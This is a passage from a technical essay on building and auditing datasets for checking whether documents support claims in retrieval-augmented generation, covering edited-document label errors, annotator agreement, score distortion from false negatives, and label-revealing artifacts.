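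*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* offers similar evidence, though it is weaker than it first appears. Human assessors who worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels found no support for 35% of the sentences, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. Much of this difference comes from the choice between "no support" and "partial support", which both count as negative here. With those two labels combined, the assessors rejected 59% of the sentences and GPT-4o rejected 54%. The assessors were not always right, either. Another person who reread a sample of the disagreements sided with GPT-4o in 51% of the cases and with the original assessor in 31%.

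Careful annotators can also disagree because they allow different amounts of background knowledge. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labeled 2,044 sentences from LLM-written summaries, with a separate category for those that need outside knowledge. One summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. The article mentioned only his six green jackets, so a reader has to know that the tournament's winner receives one. About 9% of the sentences fell into this category, while roughly 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinated. If such sentences are as common in RAG answers, a project's decision to accept or reject them could change its number of negatives considerably. If the project rejects them, an untrained model that accepts them would seem to miss errors when it is following a different rule.

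Random labeling mistakes are a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-v3's misses. Llama rejected at least 81% of the same negatives, and it couldn't have learned from its training data which test statements annotators had mislabeled by accident. It could, however, have learned a consistent labeling rule from that data, even a debatable one.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the verifier is for. If a company has written its own definition of support and wants a verifier that applies it, training on edited documents seems to be a cheap way to get one. A builder who wants a verifier for other systems and other standards needs more evidence. It would be useful to retest the untrained models with the annotators' full instructions and a few labeled examples, or with thresholds adjusted on the development set. If Llama still led, strictness could not explain its whole lead. Testing every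 model on natural errors labeled by different people would be better still.

The red highlights further complicate the comparison. In the TREC study, exact agreement between people and GPT-4o was 56% when people worked independently and 72% when they saw GPT-4o's labels, although the two groups of sentences covered different topics. CiteCheck's first-stage annotators saw only which passages an LLM had marked as important, a weaker hint than a label. If the highlights still led them to overlook evidence elsewhere in the documents, the training and test labels would share that bias, and Llama could gain accuracy by learning it.

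## Whether the edited document really fails to support the claim

An editor can carry out an edit exactly as instructed and still leave the claim supported. Suppose a document $D$ supports a claim $c$, and $D'$ is the edited version. The label "unsupported" is *valid* if $D' \not\models c$, meaning that the edited document as a whole does not fully support the claim when judged by the same standard as every other document in the dataset. Checking only the edited sentence is not enough to establish this.

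Edits to a document behind the claim "The carry-on limit is 5 kilograms per passenger" could fail in five ways:

| Failure | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Residual support elsewhere | The editor deletes the limit, but a later paragraph mentions each passenger's 5-kilogram cabin allowance. | The document still supports the claim. |
| Support by inference | The editor deletes the limit, but the document says that two passengers may take 10 kilograms into the cabin, half each. | The document still supports the claim. |
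| Change to a detail the claim doesn't need | "Staff weigh bags at the gate" becomes "Staff weigh bags at check-in". | The document still supports the claim. |
| Self-contradiction | One sentence now gives a limit of 7 kilograms, but another still gives 5. | The label depends on a rule for conflicting documents. |
| Claim never supported | The original passage gave the 5-kilogram limit for children only, and the editor changes it to 7. | The negative label is right, but the label on the original pair was wrong. |

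In the first three cases, a verifier that accepts the claim is right, but the dataset counts its answer as a mistake.

### How support survives an edit

Long documents often repeat the same information. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can check citations to single pages of scanned documents. For part of the test, a program made 682 faulty citations, for example by pointing a correct claim to the wrong page or by changing a number. A second program then searched each document for evidence that the citation was still correct. It removed 40 citations because the "wrong" page also contained the fact, and 32 because the document happened to support the altered claim. Without this search, up to about one in ten of the supposed errors would have been mislabeled. In a sample of the remaining examples, people still disagreed with about 7% of the automatic labels.

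Because of such repetition, Deng and colleagues had three LLMs search for unmarked evidence before deleting it. When they trained a verifier without this search, its score for picking out the right evidence on a set of climate claims fell from 67% to 41%. They attribute the drop to support left in the shortened documents. But the search raised the same score from 45% to 67% even among verifiers trained only on full documents. The search also gives a model more complete lists of evidence to learn from, which probably explains most of the gap. Without the search, the verifier's verdicts were slightly more accurate on the climate claims but less accurate on three other datasets, so the harm from leftover support is hard to measure in this experiment.

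It is harder to rule out that the edited document still implies the claim than that it repeats the deleted information, because a search for matching words won't find an implication. In about half of the omissions in *MiniCheck*'s five-step procedure, the claim could still be inferred from the remaining text.

Some edits change the wording without changing the meaning. *Truth or Mirage?* (Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to list the claims in a Wikipedia passage, falsify one of them, and write a new passage containing the false version. In two failed attempts, GPT-4 changed a journalist who "authored" an article to one who "wrote" it, and Washington's "milder" winters to "warmer" ones. Such failures were rare, since five linguists accepted 98.6% of the falsified claims they checked. Writing the passages was less reliable. The linguists accepted only 89.2% of them, mostly because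 GPT-4 had left out or altered some of the claims. They checked whether each passage contained the claims on its list, which doesn't quite establish that it no longer supports the original claim.

A dataset needs a rule for documents that contradict themselves. The labeling instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking the facts in long texts, have a separate category for evidence that conflicts on the point in question, but a dataset with only two labels does not. Excluding these documents is probably the best choice, because either label is defensible when the same text contains both "5 kilograms" and "7 kilograms".

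*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) includes a claim that its evidence never fully supported. The claim is that Russian troops captured the village of Basivka, and it gives casualty figures for strikes on two Ukrainian cities. The printed evidence says only that Russia launched an offensive into the surrounding region. The edited version, which moves the offensive to Poland, doesn't support the claim, but neither does the original. A verifier would be right to reject both versions, but if a dataset labels the original as positive, rejecting it would count as a mistake.

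### CoverageBench-Negate

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built CoverageBench-Negate by editing tens of thousands of documents. The dataset tests whether search systems can find documents that contradict what language models learned in training. It starts from 3,496 short claims and 116,842 links between a claim and a supporting document. An LLM negated each claim, then edited the linked documents to support the negated version. Pairing the original claim with an edited document gives a negative example for a verifier.

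For each link, the LLM had to quote the passage that supports the claim and rewrite only that passage. In one case, it changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" so that the count "often remains elevated". Simple programs checked the length of the edit and whether the old passage was gone. The LLM then judged whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim, now supported the negated one, and otherwise kept its content. An edit that failed got one more attempt. Just over half of the links survived:

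| Outcome | Share of links | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Negated claim conflicted with another claim on the topic | 5.7% | about 6,700 |
| LLM found no supporting passage | 35.9% | about 41,900 |
| Edit was empty or failed the checks twice | 4.2% | about 4,900 |
| Edited pair entered the dataset | 54.2% | 63,372 |

The 35.9% does not measure how many links were wrong, because while some of these documents may never have supported the claim, in others the support may be spread over several sentences, or the LLM may have overlooked it. Dropping all of them removes many claims that were never supported, but also makes the dataset simpler, because claims with a single supporting passage are more likely to remain. Abrishamchian and colleagues did not analyze how the dropped links differ from the rest.

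Once the LLM had found a supporting passage, about 93% of the edits passed the check that the document no longer supported the claim. This figure is less reassuring because the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, found the passages, edited them and judged the results. A model that overlooks a second supporting passage when looking for evidence will often overlook it again when judging the edited document.

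Abrishamchian and colleagues therefore had Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different company, judge every pair again. By its judgment, 78% of the pairs met all three criteria, and between 87% and 97% met each individual criterion. A verification dataset needs only the first criterion, that the edited document no longer supports the original claim. By Gemma's judgment, then, between 3% and 13% of the pairs would be wrongly labeled as negative examples, well below the 22% that failed at least one criterion.

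Two people also rated 120 of the pairs. One judged that the original claim had lost its support in 88% of them, the other in only 58%. They agreed on about 64% of the pairs for this kind of question. If that figure applies exactly to this criterion, both raters found the support gone in about 55% of the pairs, both found it still there in about 9%, and they disagreed about the other 36%. The share of false labels in the sample could therefore be between 9% and 45%, depending on who is right about the disputed pairs.

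Two people with such different habits would often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_e = 0.88 \times 0.58 + 0.12 \times 0.42 \approx 0.56$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two raters seem to have interpreted "support" differently.

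None of these percentages is a rate for the whole dataset, because the sample was stratified. Abrishamchian and colleagues sorted the pairs into "pass", "review" and "fail" by measuring how similar the edited document was to the two claims and to the original document, then drew 60, 30 and 30 pairs from these groups. Suppose the edits had removed the support in 95% of the "pass" pairs, 80% of the "review" pairs and 50% of the "fail" pairs. The rate in the sample would be 80%. If "pass" pairs made up 90% of the dataset, "review" pairs 6% and "fail" pairs 4%, the rate for the whole dataset would be 92%. If the shares were 30%, 30% and 40%, it would be 73%. An estimate for the whole dataset requires the raters' results for each group, weighted by that group's share of the 63,372 pairs.

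### The audit of counterfactual evidence

Sun and colleagues studied whether a verifier that already has the right answer keeps it after reading misleading evidence. They took claims that fact-checkers had labeled true or false and had GPT-4o produce evidence for the opposite verdict, either by replacing names, dates and places or by writing new evidence. Three people checked 100 of the results. By majority vote, the evidence still concerned the same claim in 95% of cases, contained the intended conflict in 91% and pointed to the intended wrong verdict in 88%. Agreement among the three checkers, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.76.

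The 88% matches the figure from the more generous of CoverageBench-Negate's two raters, but the two audits used different criteria. Sun and colleagues required the new evidence to refute the claim, whereas a negative example only requires that the evidence no longer support it. In one of their examples, the claim is that the tax code rewards companies for moving jobs overseas, and the new evidence describes incentives for investing at home. This doesn't clearly refute the claim, but it no longer supports it, so it would make a valid negative example.

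The sample also included false claims, for which GPT-4o had to create support instead of removing it. One of these claims was that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts, but the new evidence describes rising premiums and limited access to care and doesn't mention the state's finances. Such mistakes lower the 88% but don't affect the negative examples. The rate of valid negatives could well be higher than 88%, although with only 100 examples, sampling error alone gives a range of about 80% to 93%.

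The much higher agreement is probably due in part to the material. Replacing "Yemen" with "Oman" throughout a short passage leaves less room for disagreement than changing one sentence in a long document.

### What false negatives do to a score

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples labeled negative are in fact still supported. If a verifier flags a share $d$ of the true negatives and a share $f$ of the mislabeled ones, its measured detection rate is

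$$m=(1-\varepsilon)\,d+\varepsilon f.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 10%, a perfect verifier scores 90%, and one that flags everything scores 100%. The table adds two more realistic verifiers, a thorough one that reads the whole document and a hasty one that checks only the sentence that looks most relevant.

| Verifier | True negatives flagged | Mislabeled examples flagged | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
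| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thorough | 94% | 5% | 85% |
| Hasty | 91% | 60% | 88% |

The hasty verifier is worse in both respects but gets the higher score. In general, a worse verifier B overtakes a better verifier A when

$$d_A-d_B<\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,(f_B-f_A).$$

Balanced accuracy detects a verifier that flags every claim as unsupported, because that verifier scores 0% on the positive examples. It may not detect a hasty verifier that checks only the most relevant sentence. In an unedited document, that sentence usually supports the claim, so the hasty verifier will do well on ordinary positives. It fails when the obvious sentence has been removed but the support is somewhere else in the document. Those examples are falsely labeled as unsupported, so its mistakes are scored as correct.

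A builder who knows $\varepsilon$ but not $f$ can still bound the true detection rate between $(m-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $m/(1-\varepsilon)$. For a measured rate of 85% and $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the range is 83% to 94%. This range is wider than the margin of error with 500 negatives, and adding more examples with the same share of false labels won't narrow it.

False labels matter less in training, where a model can average over many examples. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, make this point about examples with no single right answer, which they consider usable for training but poor for ranking models. Averaging helps less if the errors follow a pattern. If many documents are labeled unsupported because the obvious sentence is missing, even though they contain support elsewhere, a model could learn to label claims unsupported whenever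 that sentence is missing.

### How corrected labels reversed a ranking

The other part of Qian and colleagues' test shows such a reversal in real data. They had six LLMs answer questions about scanned documents and cite a page for each claim. A program then marked a citation as wrong if the claim contained the right answer but the cited page was not on a list of pages with the evidence, which produced 2,468 apparent errors. Two people checked the doubtful ones and found that 450 of the cited pages did support the claim. They disagreed about another 109, which left 1,909 genuine errors. Nobody had edited these documents, but the labels failed in the same way as with residual support, because the evidence also appeared somewhere that the list did not include.

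Their system, also called AtomCite, checks each claim against both an image of the page and the text a program extracted from it. They compared it with a version that gets only the extracted text and so misses stamps, handwriting and table layout. Each range in the table covers three underlying LLMs.

| | With page images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, automatic labels | 79% to 82% | 89% to 90% |
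| Detection rate, corrected labels | 97% to 99% | nearly 100% |
| False alarm rate on the 450 supported claims | 5% to 12% | 44% to 49% |
| Balanced accuracy, corrected labels | 93% to 96% | 75% to 78% |

With the automatic labels, the text-only version looked clearly better. It rejected nearly half of the 450 supported claims, often because it could not read the evidence, and each of these rejections counted as a success. Even with the corrected labels, its detection rate is slightly higher because it flags so many claims. The ranking reverses only when the 450 claims count as positives, so that rejecting them counts as a false alarm.

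The audit may have favored AtomCite, because people read the 608 citations where AtomCite had disagreed with the automatic label, and corrections there could only help it. Qian and colleagues therefore also had them read the 306 citations that only the competing versions had disputed. Of the labels AtomCite disputed, 73% were wrong, compared with 2% of those disputed only by the competing versions. A random sample of 50 from the 1,554 citations that no version disputed contained no wrong labels. An error rate of about 7% among those 1,554 is still consistent with the sample, but the corrected ranking holds even at that rate.

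### Errors in established benchmarks

Wrong labels are also common in datasets without deliberate edits. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,749 examples from 14 verification benchmarks. Four LLMs judged each example, and three LLM judges then assessed their reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the official label. People read the 344 examples that remained and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%), such as a statement that has "1000" where the document has "1000.3".

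Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved a 7-billion-parameter version of *MiniCheck*'s verifier from second place to fifth among nine models, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The number of examples labeled unsupported dropped from about 870 to 693, and the number labeled supported rose slightly. This implies that at least about 70 of the 117 wrong labels were on claims that the document did support. Annotators seem to miss support more often than they imagine it, and support is easy to miss in a long or difficult document.

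Seo and colleagues warn that these rates don't apply to the 14 benchmarks as a whole, because they had already filtered the examples and balanced the labels. The selection also favors LLMs. People reviewed only labels that at least one of four LLMs had disputed, so any mistake that all four shared with the annotators remains. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and the other ranked models may well share some of their tendencies. A smaller specialized verifier had less to gain from the corrections.

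### How to audit edited pairs

Raters should see only the claim and the edited document, with no sign of what changed. Qian and colleagues showed raters a claim and a page, in shuffled order, without labels or verdicts. CiteCheck's colored marks draw attention away from the rest of the document, where any remaining support for the claim would be.

Some of the pairs should be unedited. If raters know that every document has lost its evidence, they can reach the expected verdict without reading closely. Unedited pairs with well-checked labels also reveal the raters' own mistakes. Suppose that raters accept a share $q$ of the edited pairs as supported. If they wrongly accept a share $u$ of known negatives and wrongly reject a share $f$ of known positives, the estimated share of false labels is

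$$\varepsilon=\frac{q-u}{1-f-u}.$$

Suppose raters accept 12% of the edited pairs and wrongly reject 3% of known positives. The share of false labels then depends mostly on $u$, the rate at which raters wrongly accept known negatives. About 10.5% of the labels are false if $u$ is 2%, but only 2.3% are if $u$ is 10%, because most of the acceptances are then rater errors. The known negatives should be natural errors that several people have confirmed, because a document on the wrong subject is too easy to reject. No rater should see both versions of the same document.

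A judge from another model family can check every pair cheaply and flag labels for people to review. Suppose it flags 400 of 5,000 labels as false. Raters read all 400 and find that 240 are false, then read a random 300 of the other 4,600 and find 3 more. The estimate for the whole dataset is $240 + 0.01 \times 4{,}600 = 286$ false labels, or 5.7%. Reading only the flagged cases would have missed an estimated 46 false labels, just as screening for natural errors misses some.

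The judge's verdict also depends on what it is shown. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether RAG systems decline to answer from altered documents, has an LLM check each edit against eight points, including whether the edit changed only its target and whether a system would refuse for the right reason. These checks are useful for assessing the quality of the edit, but the prompt also includes the original document and the expected result, so they don't independently verify the label. For an independent check, the judge should see the same two texts as the human raters.

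Asking an LLM a question that the claim answers, and checking whether its answer changes after the edit, is not a reliable test of whether the document still supports the claim. The model can give the same answer from memory or by a lucky guess. *SELD* (2026) studied how shortening a text can silently remove evidence. In 63% to 78% of its test pairs, a model's answer stayed the same both when the researchers deleted a key sentence and when they deleted a control sentence of equal length. On one set of questions, models repeated a correct answer 18% to 22% of the time after the text had stopped supporting it.

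If many models have already taken a test, their answers can point to suspicious labels. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They model the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with the official label as

$$c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ sets how steep the curve is, and $c$ is the agreement expected from a very weak model. The important number is $d$, the agreement expected from an extremely strong one. For a correct label it should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit each question once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$, and suspect the label if the second version fits better. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong according to a panel of strong LLMs. Simply counting how many of the ten best models disagreed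 with the label did almost as well, at 91.5%.

Their benchmarks test preferences and factual knowledge. Edited documents raise an extra difficulty, because a subtle edit that deceives every strong model makes them all disagree with the label, just as a false label would. Deleting all the suspicious pairs would therefore remove some of the hardest valid examples, so a person should read the pairs first.

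Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, so it isn't enough to report on its own. If two raters each call 95% of the pairs unsupported and agree on 92%, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is only 0.16. Reporting how many pairs both raters accepted, how many both rejected and how many they disagreed about avoids this problem, and would have made the CoverageBench-Negate result much easier to interpret.

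The sample also has to be large enough. If 300 randomly chosen pairs contain no false labels, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the $3/q$ rule used earlier for natural error rates. Six false labels in 300 give an estimate of 2%, with a range of roughly 0.9% to 4.3%. These figures assume that the pairs are independent. CoverageBench-Negate has about 21 edited documents for each claim, and one badly negated claim could make all of their labels false. An auditor should therefore sample claims first, then one document for each.

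A sample of this size is probably enough for training data, but every negative in a test set should get a blind reading. At 50 cents a label, two readings of 500 edited pairs cost $500. Seo and colleagues' readers needed about four minutes for each of their difficult examples. At that pace and $60 an hour, the same readings would cost $4,000.

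## Clues that reveal the label without verification

Even when every label in a dataset is correct, a verifier can score well without comparing claims with documents. Suppose the dataset's builder has an LLM edit the documents in all the negative examples and none of the positive ones. A verifier that recognizes edited text can then label every example correctly without using the claim.

An *artifact* is a feature that the construction method introduces and that predicts the label without any comparison of claim and document. It is a pattern across many examples, so people who check them one at a time won't notice it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). A second reader can find a wrong label by rereading the pair, because the error is confined to that example.

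A verifier might flag a claim as unsupported whenever its document looks edited. If it recognizes 90% of edited documents and mistakes 5% of unedited ones for edited, its balanced accuracy is 92.5% on a test where only the unsupported claims are paired with edited documents. On natural errors, where no document has been edited, it flags 5% of both unsupported and supported claims, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

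Learning to recognize the edits can't raise a model's score on CiteCheck's unedited test set, but it could still waste some of the model's training.

### Length, wording and broken flow

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) is a dataset of 6,294 claims about US Supreme Court rulings. An LLM wrote true claims from expert summaries of the cases, and another step turned some of them into plausible false ones. The false claims at first averaged 212 characters and often contained conditions beginning with "unless", so a model could have learned to label long, heavily qualified claims as false. An LLM then rewrote each false claim as a short general principle, which cut the average to 108 characters. This may have left a subtler clue, because only the false claims went through the extra rewriting.

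The length of an answer can help reveal its label. In PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company filings, the same LLM wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, compared 15,443 pairs of these answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones at most 55. Flagging every answer longer than 55 words would therefore give a balanced accuracy of roughly 75% without checking any answer against a filing.

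Some length differences don't come from the construction method. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer both in the HaluEval dataset and among answers that a model wrote without instructions to make mistakes. One likely reason is that longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Length then does help predict errors, but a verifier that relies on it still isn't checking the claims.

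LLMs also have recognizable habits of wording. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier that correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words barely lowered its accuracy, which also stayed above 90% when another LLM rephrased or translated the responses. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that when an LLM paraphrases a text, the style shifts toward the LLM's own. An LLM that rewrites whole documents therefore probably leaves many signs of its style. CiteCheck's edits change only a few words, so they should leave far fewer.

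Some clues come from formatting rather than language. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) audited benchmarks for spotting machine-written scientific text. A simple classifier that used only surface features, not content, matched or beat the winners of the corresponding competitions. In some of the data, the main clue was whitespace left over from how the benchmark's builders collected the human documents. A verification dataset could easily have the same problem if an LLM returns its edited documents with different line breaks or quotation marks.

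The edit itself can also read badly. Swapping names produced "Amritsar, Illinois" in Ju and colleagues' data, which a reader can tell is wrong without knowing the claim. Deletions are usually less obvious. If an editor removes the figure from the baggage rules, the document still mentions luggage "over the limit" but never gives a limit. Real documents are sometimes this vague too, but if the vague documents in a dataset are nearly always negatives, a verifier can learn to flag vagueness.

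### Conflict with what the verifier already knows

Changing a fact in a document often makes the document false. A verifier given Ju and colleagues' altered Lourdes passage, for instance, might flag the example simply because the new name is wrong. It might also accept the original claim from memory, whatever the passage says.

These two habits push the score in opposite directions, even when verifiers are equally good at comparing texts. Suppose two verifiers can each catch 70% of these negatives by comparing the texts. The first also recognizes half of the changed facts as false and flags those documents without a comparison, which raises its detection rate to $0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 85\%$. The second remembers half of the claims as true and accepts them without a comparison, which lowers its rate to $0.5 \times 70\% = 35\%$.

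The first verifier's high score is more misleading than the second's low score. Natural errors mostly involve genuine documents, so recognizing false facts will rarely help the first verifier in use. The second verifier's weakness matters in practice because RAG systems often state something true and cite a page that doesn't mention it. The test may still exaggerate how often this matters, since all of its claims are true and many are well known. Deleting a fact from a document instead of changing it removes the clue that a false fact gives, but a verifier can still answer from memory.

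Ju and colleagues deliberately create conflicts between a passage and what a model has memorized. When the two agree, a correct answer could come from either, and only a conflict shows which one the model used. This is a good reason to include changed facts in a dataset, as long as they appear in the positives as well as the negatives.

Memory can also cause false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether verifiers can tell genuine bibliography entries from faulty ones. The LLMs in its main comparison had to judge the entries from memory. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine entries in the development set, mostly for papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of genuine entries for papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve LLMs flagged more than half of these newer entries. A verifier that treats unfamiliar statements as suspect could likewise wrongly flag claims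 that a company's internal documents support.

A builder can measure the role of memory by first running the verifier on each claim without the document. If its detection rate with the document is much lower for claims it accepted in that first run, memory is probably overriding the text.

### How to test for artifacts

In a *partial-input test*, a researcher trains a new classifier on only one part of each example, such as the document, and tests it on the same part of held-out examples. If the classifier predicts the label better than guessing, that part contains a clue. Two other tests check for traces of the editor.

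| Test | Warning sign | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier sees only the document | It predicts the label | Clues that also require the claim |
| Classifier sees only the claim | It predicts the label, from wording or from memory | Clues in the document |
| Classifier learns to tell edited from unedited text | It succeeds, so the editing is visible | Whether a verifier makes use of this |
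| Verifier meets edits by a model it was not trained on | Its detection rate drops | Habits that all LLM editors share |

If every negative has an edited document and no positive does, the first and third tests are identical. The second test matters most for datasets with edited claims, because a claim-only classifier can't do better than chance when each claim appears once with the original document and once with the edited one. In the fourth test, a steady score rules out dependence on one editor's habits, but the negatives are still the only edited examples. *HalluPeer* reports such a steady score, with results that barely changed when other LLMs inserted the errors.

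The original and altered versions of a document should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a classifier may recognize the document and notice that it has changed. In Kim and colleagues' hidden test set, 109 of the 244 faulty entries are altered versions of papers that appear as genuine entries in the public data.

FEVER is the best-known dataset to fail a partial-input test. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the claims alone. It chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and came within 8 points of a leading system that also used the evidence. The annotators' phrasing explained much of this result. In the training claims, 83% of the uses of "did not" and 87% of the uses of "refused to" were in claims labeled Refuted.

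The classifier had been trained on Wikipedia before it saw FEVER, so memorized facts could also explain part of that score. As a check, a simpler model was trained with two sets of word representations. It scored 57.3% with representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, so world knowledge added only about 3 points. World knowledge would probably add far more with a current LLM, which would make a high claim-only score harder to interpret.

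*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) repeated the claim-only test with a newer model. On Supported and Refuted claims only, the model got 79% right without the evidence and 92% with it. Claims alone reveal much less about the label in *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that also uses tables as evidence. A claim-only classifier scored 58% on it, against 56% for always choosing the most common label.

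In HaluEval, the clue is how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that this similarity alone reached an AUROC of 0.98, where AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random hallucinated example above a random correct one. On two datasets of freely written model answers, it was no better than guessing. A verifier in use doesn't have the reference answer, so 0.98 doesn't measure how well a classifier would do with the answer alone. But the prompts in the paper's HaluEval experiments contained both the reference answer and the hallucinated one, and some detectors scored between 0.85 and 1.00 on datasets built this way. On RAGTruth, a set of freely written RAG answers, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

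### Reading a low or high score

Kim and colleagues gave a simple classifier eight surface features of each bibliography entry, such as title length, the number of authors and whether the entry had a DOI (a permanent identifier). The classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always choosing the more common label. This 4.6-point gap is below the 5 points they treat as evidence of an exploitable shortcut.

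That is a narrow pass. With 1,119 entries, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the true lead could be from about 2 to 7 points. The eight features almost certainly contain some information about the label, though not much. The classifier never saw the words of the title and could only add up the effects of separate features, so a large language model trained on the full entries might find much more information.

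They also warn that their result doesn't show that synthetic and real errors are equivalent. For nine types of error, they compared the title length, number of authors and year of synthetic and real entries, and found no significant difference in six. But there were only about 5 to 20 real entries per type, so the comparison could detect only large differences. More than one field was wrong in 79% of the real faulty entries, compared with 13% of those made by altering genuine entries. This probably makes the altered entries harder to catch, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 88% of the entries with one wrong field and 95% of those with several.

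A dataset can have a low partial-input score and still contain a clue that requires both texts. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each sentence in a pair. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did alone, so a classifier that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance.

A milder case occurs in SNLI, a dataset in which models decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, even though a noun like "camera" can't show whether a boy is crying. PHANTOM has a similar clue in how much wording an answer shares with the filing. Hallucinated answers mostly share a moderate amount, while many faithful ones either copy the filing closely or hardly overlap with it.

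A high partial-input score shows that clues are available, but a verifier may still ignore them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly. They kept the second sentence and rewrote the first so that the correct label changed. For example, they changed the setting in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara, which made "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" true instead of false.

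A model that relied only on the second sentence would have kept its old answer and been wrong. The tested model was right in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "implied". It had clearly learned to use the first sentence, even though its training data contained strong artifacts.

Schuster and colleagues tested models trained on FEVER with new claims and evidence, written so that each claim and each piece of evidence appeared once with each label, a design VitaminC later used on a larger scale. Three models that had scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's own examples scored 56% to 59% on the new test. The models probably did worse mainly because they relied on phrases like "did not". But much of the new evidence contradicts well-known facts (in one case, Aristotle never visits Athens), so the models may have made some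 of the mistakes by relying on remembered facts instead.

### Neutral edits and the two-by-two design

The usual repair is to edit some of the positives as well. A *neutral edit* is a rewrite by the same editor that leaves the support intact. With neutral edits and some natural errors, a test set can contain all four combinations of editing and support:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
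| Unedited | Original positive | Natural negative |
| Edited | Positive with a neutral edit | Negative with the support removed |

The next table shows the share of examples in each group that each of three imaginary verifiers flags. The "usual test" compares unedited positives with edited negatives, and the "full test" weights all four groups equally.

| | Edit detector | Mixed | Claim checker |
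|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, supported | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Edited, supported | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Unedited, unsupported | 5% | 50% | 82% |
| Edited, unsupported | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| **Balanced accuracy, usual test** | 92.5% | 93.5% | 89% |
| **Balanced accuracy, full test** | 50% | 74% | 87.5% |

The claim checker comes last on the usual test and first on the full one. To separate the two abilities, let $F$ be the share of examples flagged, with 0 for unedited and 1 for edited documents, and $+$ for supported and $-$ for unsupported claims:

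$$\text{support effect}=\tfrac12\big[(F_{0-}-F_{0+})+(F_{1-}-F_{1+})\big]$$

$$\text{editing effect}=\tfrac12\big[(F_{1+}-F_{0+})+(F_{1-}-F_{0-})\big]$$

The edit detector has a support effect of 0 points and an editing effect of 85 points. The mixed verifier has a support effect of 48.5 points and an editing effect of 38.5, and the claim checker has a support effect of 75 and an editing effect of 3.

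Natural negatives are the most expensive group to collect. A builder who can't afford them can still identify the edit detector by comparing the two edited groups, on which the three verifiers have balanced accuracies of 50%, 76% and 88%.

In training data, edits stop revealing the label only when equal shares of the positives and negatives are edited. If a share $t$ of the negatives and a share $s$ of the positives have edited documents, a perfect edit detector has a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac12(1+t-s)$. When all negatives are edited, neutral edits to half of the positives lower this only from 100% to 75%, because an unedited document still guarantees a positive. In CiteCheck, 90% of the negatives are edited, so 90% of the positives would need neutral edits. One neutral edit for each of CiteCheck's 4,898 edited negatives would cost about $2,600 with human checking, on top of at least $8,165.

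The same LLM should make both kinds of edit. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a classifier had at most 60% accuracy in telling apart texts that one model had produced with different sampling settings, where guessing gives 50%. For pairs of models of different sizes from one family, accuracy was between 63% and 86%.

### What goes wrong without the fourth group

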